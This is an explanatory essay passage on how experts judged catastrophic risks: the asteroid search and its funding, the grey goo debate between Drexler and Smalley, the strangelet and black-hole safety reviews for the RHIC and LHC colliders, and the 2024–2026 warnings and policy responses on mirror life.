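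Searching for asteroids can lower the estimated death toll from impacts even if no asteroid is deflected. The Spaceguard committee expected to find about three quarters of the dangerous objects, since it could not count on spotting comets approaching the Sun for the first time. If none of the objects it found were on course to hit the Earth, the expected toll would drop from 2,000 deaths a year to 500. The search would save lives only in the unlikely event that it found an object heading for the Earth in time to deflect it. Otherwise, astronomers would learn that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

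### Teller, Sagan and the giggle factor

The second study, on deflection, began with a workshop at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in January 1992. Edward Teller attended, still promoting the missile shield that he had defended against Sagan's nuclear winter. His protégé Lowell Wood had argued that very small asteroids were a great danger, and many of the weapons researchers had prepared talks on shooting them down with missile-defence technology. The astronomers objected that such objects burn up in the atmosphere. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, put the risk from anything below 10 megatons at virtually zero. (That was slightly too confident. In 2013 an 18-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with far less energy than that and injured more than 1,000 people.)

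Reporters were suspicious because the organisers had kept them out. Newspapers asked whether the old Cold Warriors were looking for a new enemy, and the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "the killer asteroids are coming!" Teller also wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Astronomers already faced what Chapman calls the "giggle factor". Columnists had mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts.

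Teller, the most famous scientist at Los Alamos, may well have set the asteroid search programme back. Chapman thinks the ridicule and the controversy over Teller were part of the reason NASA kept its distance. The agency printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. It had offered $1.5 million to improve the existing searches, but by 1993 the sum had shrunk to less than $500,000. Wesley Huntress, who became head of NASA's space science, also saw the search as competing with the basic research he preferred.

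The workshop also drew in Carl Sagan, who debated Teller in Tucson in January 1993. Sagan accepted that impacts were dangerous, but worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He made this argument in Parade, where he had also written about nuclear winter. Chapman credits him with sharpening the debate over deflection, but not with increasing NASA's budget.

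### The comet and the budget

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker had discovered the comet with David Levy the year before. Chapman believes the subject might have languished without this collision, which let the public watch a kind of event that had been a theoretical curiosity.

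Before the impacts had finished, Congress asked NASA for a new plan. The House science committee wanted NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids larger than 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit. Shoemaker chaired the planning group and again finished late. NASA sent his report to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the survey. By then, Republicans had taken over the House and Dawson had left. Congress held no hearings on the plan, which would have cost about $60 million over ten years.

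The next push came from a mistaken warning. On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning a day later. At hearings in May, as Hollywood was releasing two films about impacts, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA promised to roughly double its spending and opened an office for the search in July. It was beginning to act on the House committee's 1994 request, though people often date the 1 km mandate to 1998. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reported that by early 2004 astronomers had found well over half of the estimated 1,100 asteroids of that size.

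In 2005 Congress directed NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to devastate a region on impact. Congress provided no money for the search, and NASA's spending stayed at roughly $4 million a year for five years. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) traces the later growth to other priorities. In 2010 the Obama administration dropped plans to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as their destination instead, so NASA needed to locate more asteroids. The budget rose again in 2014, when NASA proposed towing a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. The Chelyabinsk explosion probably did not cause that increase, because the White House had already settled the budget request when it happened.

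The figures below come from Chapman, Dreier and the NASA Office of Inspector General's 2014 audit, *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*.

| Year | What had happened since the previous row | NASA's spending | Progress of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Chicxulub paper (1991), Spaceguard report (1992) | Under $0.5 million in new grants | A few discoveries a month |
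| Early 1998 | Shoemaker–Levy 9 (1994) | $1.4–1.8 million a year | Fewer than 500 near-Earth objects known |
| 2004 | False alarm and new NASA office (1998) | About $4 million a year | Well over half of asteroids above 1 km found |
| 2014 | 140-metre mandate (2005), asteroid plans for astronauts (2010) | $40.5 million a year | About 95% of objects above 1 km found |
| 2019 | Money for a deflection test (from 2016) | $157 million a year | About 40% of asteroids above 140 m found |

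The crater and the comet made the danger much more credible, but neither they nor eminent advocates did much to increase the search budget. Specialists little known to the public, such as Morrison and Shoemaker, kept a costed plan in front of one congressional committee until embarrassment, and then the astronaut programme, made it convenient to fund. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), Morrison told Congress that ten years earlier there had been very little support outside that committee for dealing with the hazard.

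### Did the scientists promote the threat for their own benefit?

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, made the most developed case against the campaigners. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) argues that a small group of astronomers promoted asteroids as a threat to civilisation and repeatedly met with missile-defence scientists to discuss how to stop them. It also argues that the astronomers' story about technology saving the Earth led them towards weapons in space and helped to make such weapons seem legitimate. A commentary in Times Higher Education suggested a financial motive, calling a detailed search for asteroids "a useful wheeze for getting more cash into solar system studies".

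There is plenty of evidence for the alliance. Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller, and military officials helped fund telescopes. By mid-1998 a programme that used military technology was making more than half of the world's asteroid discoveries. People with other aims also used the threat. In 1996 Chinese officials cited asteroids as a reason not to give up nuclear tests.

The charge that astronomers promoted the impact hazard for money is weaker. Other planetary astronomers resented the asteroid search because it competed with them for grants, and the Shoemakers received nothing from NASA in the year they found their famous comet. Chapman had no funding to study the hazard, and he asked the Los Alamos organisers to take his name off their report.

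The survey results are the best evidence against the charge of exaggeration. The astronomers had predicted they would probably find no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth soon, and they have found none. They also lowered their published risk estimates as the data came in, which people trying to inflate a threat would have been reluctant to do. But the results don't refute Mellor's point about weapons, because an asteroid can be a real danger and still serve as an excuse for putting bombs in space.

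### From DART to 2024 YR4

On 26 September 2022 NASA deflected an asteroid for the first time, without using a bomb. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact, 6.8 million miles from the Earth, shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. Dreier attributes Congress's early enthusiasm for DART largely to jobs, because the Maryland laboratory that managed it had no other planetary mission lined up. The test eases some of the worry about nuclear weapons, but not Sagan's worry that people could misuse the ability to steer asteroids.

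In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that the initial estimate of its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 was 1.3%. The estimate rose to about 3% in February 2025, and then further observations ruled out a collision.

Such a rise and fall in the estimated chance of an impact is normal. Suppose that astronomers can place an asteroid somewhere along a strip a million kilometres long on the day it passes, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it lies in the strip, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better measurements halved the length of the strip and the Earth were still inside it, the chance would double. It would fall to zero once further measurements narrowed the strip enough to exclude the Earth. People following the news could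 easily have taken the rising number as a sign that the danger was becoming more certain. The alert did not need a famous scientist's endorsement to get attention, because by then astronomers and space agencies had routine procedures for following up such a discovery.

Todd (2026), in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*, reports that the number of known near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000 in November 2025. The largest are nearly all accounted for, but the search for mid-sized ones is far behind schedule. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, an update from 2025, implies that NASA has found about 45% of the objects at least 140 metres wide, half of what Congress wanted by 2020. (It puts the share found by 2014 at 24%, whereas the audit published that year said 10%.)

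NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, is due to launch in 2028 and should complete the task after 10 to 12 years of operation. The NASA office in charge has one full-time federal employee, and NASA projects that the office's funding will fall sharply after 2027. In April 2029 an asteroid called Apophis, about as big as the Empire State Building, will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, close enough to see without a telescope.

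## Nanomachines and particle colliders, where leading scientists offered reassurance

Most of the eminent specialists who spoke publicly about runaway nanomachines and particle colliders told people not to worry. Neither disaster has happened, but that would be likely even if the specialists had overlooked a modest risk, so their reasons matter more than the outcome. A Nobel laureate in chemistry argued that the nanomachines were impossible. Physicists who defended the colliders noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions.

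### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build things by holding molecules in the right position to react. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. If copying took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario, which became known as grey goo, would be an existential risk in the strictest sense.

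Someone more famous repeated the warning in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted that passage in a long essay in Wired (2000). In a news story about the essay, Markoff (2000) described Joy as one of America's "leading technical authorities", though his expertise was in computers, not chemistry. By his own account, physicists had persuaded him after 1989 that nanotechnology might never work. Then in 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, and thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years.

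This was weak evidence for such a large change of mind. A working molecular switch does not show that a machine can put molecules together, let alone copy itself. No one built an assembler within the 20 years. Joy brought Drexler's argument to a much larger audience but added hardly any new evidence. He also wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response.

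### Smalley's case against assemblers

Richard Smalley of Rice University had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to guide many atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and stay attached.

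Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and Chemical & Engineering News printed the full exchange that December.

| Question | Smalley | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Does a machine need fingers? | Yes, and larger building blocks need even more of them | No. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to position the whole molecule |
| Can it work without water? | Precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, and known enzymes need water, which rules out making steel or silicon | Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site can do the work of a solvent or an enzyme |
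| Will the right reaction happen? | Pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong product | Keeping molecules apart until they are needed prevents most side reactions, and engineers can choose reactions that work |

Smalley and Drexler mainly disagreed about how many useful reactions a machine could carry out by mechanical positioning alone. Smalley thought it could only be "a very, very short list". Drexler cited the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which he said implied reliability as good as that of a computer's switches. An experiment might have settled this, but neither man had one to offer.

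Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That conclusion was too strong, because the lack of a design shows only that nobody knows how to build an assembler. Drexler had already reminded Smalley of Smalley's own saying that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong".

Smalley's argument was also more about the usefulness of assemblers than their danger. He accepted that a machine with enzymes could do precise chemistry, but objected that it could never build a radio or a laser. Grey goo, however, would only need to feed and multiply, which bacteria already do in water. A better reassurance is that a water-based replicator would share the weaknesses of living things, and that bacteria have competed for billions of years without turning the biosphere to dust. Smalley came close to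 this when he mentioned the "vulnerabilities" of a water-based machine. A reader with no chemistry can follow the point about shared weaknesses, though it does not cover the dry, rigid machines Drexler had in mind.

Smalley had reasons to want the question closed. He had spent a decade promoting a national nanotechnology programme, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that he thought talk of dangers threatened public support for it. His reassurance therefore deserves somewhat less weight, as does Drexler's defence of the idea on which he had built his career. A layperson who went by credentials would have sided with Smalley. Yet Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, so Drexler, who had no doctorate when he wrote the book, had helped to set a future laureate's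 research agenda.

### Washington and London turn to nanoparticles

Drexler wanted an independent scientific review. An earlier version of the American nanotechnology bill called for a study of the technical merits of "molecular manufacturing", his name for building with assemblers. The final text replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, a journal whose commentary sided with Drexler, reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

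The evidence that Smalley's reputation caused the change is weak. The Senate and House passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 18 and 20 November, before his exchange with Drexler appeared in print. His 2001 article may have made it easier for the lobbyists to dismiss Drexler, but companies selling products such as stain-resistant trousers had enough reason without it to avoid any association with catastrophe.

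The law still reflected the fear of replicators. The U.S. Congress ordered a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, which was to cover "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into the environment. It also told the programme to consider the ethics of using nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, less than 1%, although the other agencies could also fund safety research.

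Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) claimed that he had expected "the scientific heavy guns" to declare it safe, and the group was delighted when they did not. According to the Royal Society's web page for *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the academies' report called for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit people's exposure to them. Nanoparticles are specks of material that cannot copy themselves. Manufacturers were already using simple nanotechnology in products such as sunscreens.

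This order of priorities was reasonable, because people were already exposed to nanoparticles and toxicologists could test them. Researchers turned to nanoparticles for these reasons, not because anyone had refuted Drexler. The academies' authority did more good here than Smalley's, because they directed the government to a question that experiments could answer. Smalley had tried to end an argument before any experiment had settled it.

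### Drexler changes his mind about goo

Drexler himself did the most to play down the scenario. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called it an "obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued in a paper that machines that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. He now pictured a factory the size of a desktop printer, with a fan and small rubber feet. Nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a free-roaming replicator.

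Drexler still disagreed with Smalley, holding that physical law did not forbid runaway replication, and he blamed the fear of goo for provoking "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. His reassurance is narrower than Smalley's and easier to assess, because it rests on engineers' incentives. He acknowledged that efficiency would not deter someone who wanted to make a weapon, and he had come to see deliberate misuse as the chief danger.

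Drexler did not regret discussing the risks, but he wished he had given the scenario a less catchy name. He thought it would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

### A reassurance that started a scare

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A correspondent named Wagner worried in *Scientific American* that the collider might create a small black hole. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), Wagner's calculations indicated that this could not happen, but he added that they might be wrong.

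The physicist Frank Wilczek, who won a Nobel Prize five years later, replied that black holes were not a credible worry. He then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets, though he thought a disaster implausible. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that an attempt to calm one fear apparently set off another. Reporters picked up the possibility of strangelets and paid less attention to Wilczek's view that a disaster was implausible.

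Atomic nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains strange quarks. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a disaster would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to survive for a while, its most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make a lump. They considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone could rule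 out a disaster.

### The cosmic-ray argument

They also had evidence that did not depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Moon since it formed. If nature has run *N* collisions without a catastrophe, the chance of one per collision is probably no more than about 1/*N*, which gives a simple bound on a collider that makes *n* similar collisions:

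risk from the collider ≲ n / N

Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If the two kinds of collision were identical, the risk would be below about one in 50 quadrillion.

Cosmic-ray collisions are not identical to those at RHIC. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and RHIC collides nuclei at higher energies. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon also sends its debris flying onwards, so a strangelet might break up before it came to rest, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their debris almost standing still. The Brookhaven physicists obtained bounds on the risk from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how they allowed for these differences.

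Dar, De Rujula and Heinz addressed the speed problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some collide nearly head-on, so any strangelets they made would be slow enough for star-forming clouds to sweep up. A strangelet would then convert its star in a supernova-like event. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which gave an upper bound on the risk of one in 50 million over RHIC's ten years. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument did not rule out a strangelet that lasted long enough to do damage on Earth but decayed before it reached a star.

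Outsiders can assess the cosmic-ray argument far more easily than Smalley's intuition about chemistry, because anyone can see that the Moon still exists and astronomers with no stake in colliders can count supernovae. But they still have to trust physicists on how closely natural collisions match those in the collider. This approach also works only where something like the experiment has already happened in nature, which is not the case for advanced AI, a subject on which leading researchers openly disagree.

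### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, set out further loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). His more important criticism had little to do with physics. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether the bounds were small enough to count as safe, and multiplied them by the world's population:

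1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The weakest Brookhaven bound allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of their review, however, the Brookhaven physicists had said that even a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound of one in 500 million a year allowed a better-than-even chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

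Kent then used existing policy to estimate an acceptable level of risk. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the chance of a serious accident, which might kill about five people, below one in a million a year. By the same standard, the chance of an accident that killed everyone would have to be below about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. He thought the limit might be ten million times stricter if future generations counted too.

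Kent stressed that these were bounds, not estimates. The true risk would be zero if current theory was correct. He did not dispute the theoretical case for safety, only the claim that the cosmic-ray bounds were enough by themselves. New Scientist reported that De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. But a planner would do this to compare a small chance of killing everyone with a larger chance of killing a few people. If the bound is too high by that comparison, it cannot by itself show that the risk is acceptable.

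After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version of their assessment, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to that version. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable risk well before the experiment began.

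One could object that such strict limits would stop much useful research. Kent replied that physicists could have tightened the bounds substantially with more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, before running RHIC at full strength.

### Black holes at CERN

The question returned in 2008, when the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that advances in string theory had by then undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic ones. Wilczek may well have been right that colliders were safe, but anyone who had accepted this on his authority now needed a different reason to believe it.

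CERN's management commissioned a new review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They also gave several arguments in response to the earlier objection about speed, that a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while a slow one made in the collider stayed behind.

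1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it directly.
2. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers observe old ones. Slower-growing black holes would need billions of years to harm the Earth.

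The review offers much better reassurance than a famous scientist's verdict, because a reader who doubts Hawking's theory can still consider the evidence from stars. The review's authorship was less reassuring, since four of its five authors worked in CERN's own theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the detailed study of black holes on which the review relied, so the two were not independent checks.

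### When the analysis may be wrong

CERN's physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may not be:

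P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

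Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals do. The argument in the paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

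In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

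That episode supports both sides. Experts had missed a real flaw, as Ord and colleagues say, but once Tegmark and Bostrom had fixed it, their bound was stricter than the one Dar and colleagues had published. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the risk depends on the probability of disaster given a flaw, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what that is. They take 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit for the LHC and assume a one in 10,000 chance that its safety case is flawed. The collider then meets the limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. However, if the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be less than one death.

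Ord and colleagues apply the argument only where there is a plausible mechanism for disaster. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they point out that there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster. Colliders differ because physicists had described specific mechanisms. The same reasoning helps with grey goo. When Smalley used the word "impossible", he could mean only that his argument ruled out assemblers, and the argument itself might have been wrong.

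Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments and having other people repeat the calculations, and they praise the layered study of black holes that Mangano co-wrote. If three arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But if there were a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, such as a wrong assumption about gravity, the chance that all three failed would be at least one in 10,000.

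## Biologists and mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Mirror life is a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Biologists have no evidence about its safety comparable to the Moon's survival, which physicists could cite as evidence that colliders were safe. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards creating mirror life, argued in the journal Science that nobody should create it unless compelling new evidence showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous.

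### Left-handed and right-handed life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other as a left hand mirrors a right. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, and Louis Pasteur discovered it in 1848. Living things rely almost entirely on one form of each molecule. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA are made of right-handed nucleotides.

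Handedness matters because molecules in living things need compatible shapes to interact. An enzyme that cuts up natural proteins cannot fit their mirror images, much as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. Drug developers find this useful because a mirror-image drug may last longer in the body and provoke a weaker immune response.

In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed but would still fit one another. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) therefore expect, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, that it would live and divide just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, given food it could use. They worry about its effect on other life.

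Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and through the linings of the gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them out. Immune cells detect the bacteria with chiral receptors, then cut up the bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. If detection also failed, a few mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked, possibly in a great many host species.

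Outside the body, viruses called phages kill large numbers of bacteria, and amoebae and other microbes eat many more. A phage needs a bacterium's molecular machinery to copy itself, and a mirror bacterium's machinery would be mirror-reversed. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was completely certain normal phages could not infect mirror bacteria. With few natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread like an invasive species and keep reinfecting people, animals and crops from the environment.

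Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The phrase gives no probability, and neither did the similar phrase about human extinction in the nuclear winter debate. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that scientists did not yet have enough information for a definitive estimate.

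### How the builders changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University had already described the danger in 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein. They wrote in Science that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes their advice that anyone hoping to make mirror life should think about this "in detail before getting started".

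*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day meeting in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody in the room was an immunologist. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that planned to design and build mirror cells. Chinese, German and European Union funders also backed work on mirror biology.

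The warning about mirror life started with a grant-maker rather than a prizewinning scientist. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was known for urging caution about a genetic technology he had helped invent. Esvelt grew alarmed about mirror life, and in February 2022 he went to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, and says that none of them could.

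Through late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body may never start making antibodies against something it fails to detect. Glass said he began "feeling ill" as he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

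These changes of mind are evidence for the argument, because a scientist with a grant to build mirror cells has an incentive to dismiss the danger and is much more likely to be persuaded by a strong argument than a weak one. But the scientists sacrificed less than it may seem. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so Adamala gave up a distant ambition, whereas some of the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium gave up experiments they could have done that month. The warning also exempted most research on ordinary synthetic cells, which is Glass's speciality. And outsiders do not know how many experts heard the argument in private, remained unpersuaded and never signed.

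### What the 38 asked for

The group published its article in December 2024 along with a 299-page technical report. The signatories included two Nobel laureates, Szostak and Greg Winter of Cambridge, and the genome pioneer Craig Venter. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that 16 of the signatories were members of national academies. The laureates' names helped with publicity, but the presence of immunologists such as Hand and Mark Davis of Stanford is better evidence for the group's concerns, because the worst outcomes depend on how immune systems would respond.

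The article made several requests:

- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they will not support it.
- Nobody should make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, even without plans to assemble a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image ingredients, and passing further laws.
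- Research on individual mirror molecules should continue without new restrictions.

Before publication, Relman briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency, and other members of the group briefed the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Few scientists could have arranged so many meetings about a hypothetical organism.

### Many recommendations, few rules

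The signatories had promised a year of discussion, and several meetings followed in 2025. After an anniversary conference at Asilomar in February, participants circulated a statement opposing the creation of mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held the first international conference on the subject in June, and scientists met in Manchester in September to discuss which research to forbid. The US National Academies ran a two-day workshop later that month. The table lists the main statements and measures, and whom, if anyone, each one binds.

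| Date | Who acted | What they did | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Participants at the Asilomar meeting and others | Declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
| 2025 | Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | Reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings | Nobody |
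| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody outright, since it set no ban |
| By April 2026 | The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders | Refused to pay for research aimed at mirror organisms | Scientists who want their grants |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
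| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for "red lines" and suggested a global forum | Nobody |

Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the Asilomar statement by April 2025. *Mirror Life*, later advice from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

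Research explicitly aimed at making mirror bacteria seems to have stopped. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reported in July that no group was known to be pursuing it. But the halt is voluntary. In an earlier article, *Danger in the mirror* (2026), Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium and quoted Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one. By contrast, NIH had adopted the 1975 Asilomar rules within a day.

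Policy was still at an early stage in late 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* was preparing recommendations for governments. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* for the think tank RAND to give officials a common set of facts before they debated rules. Other researchers have turned to detecting mirror life, a precaution the signatories had suggested. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detection may now be possible.

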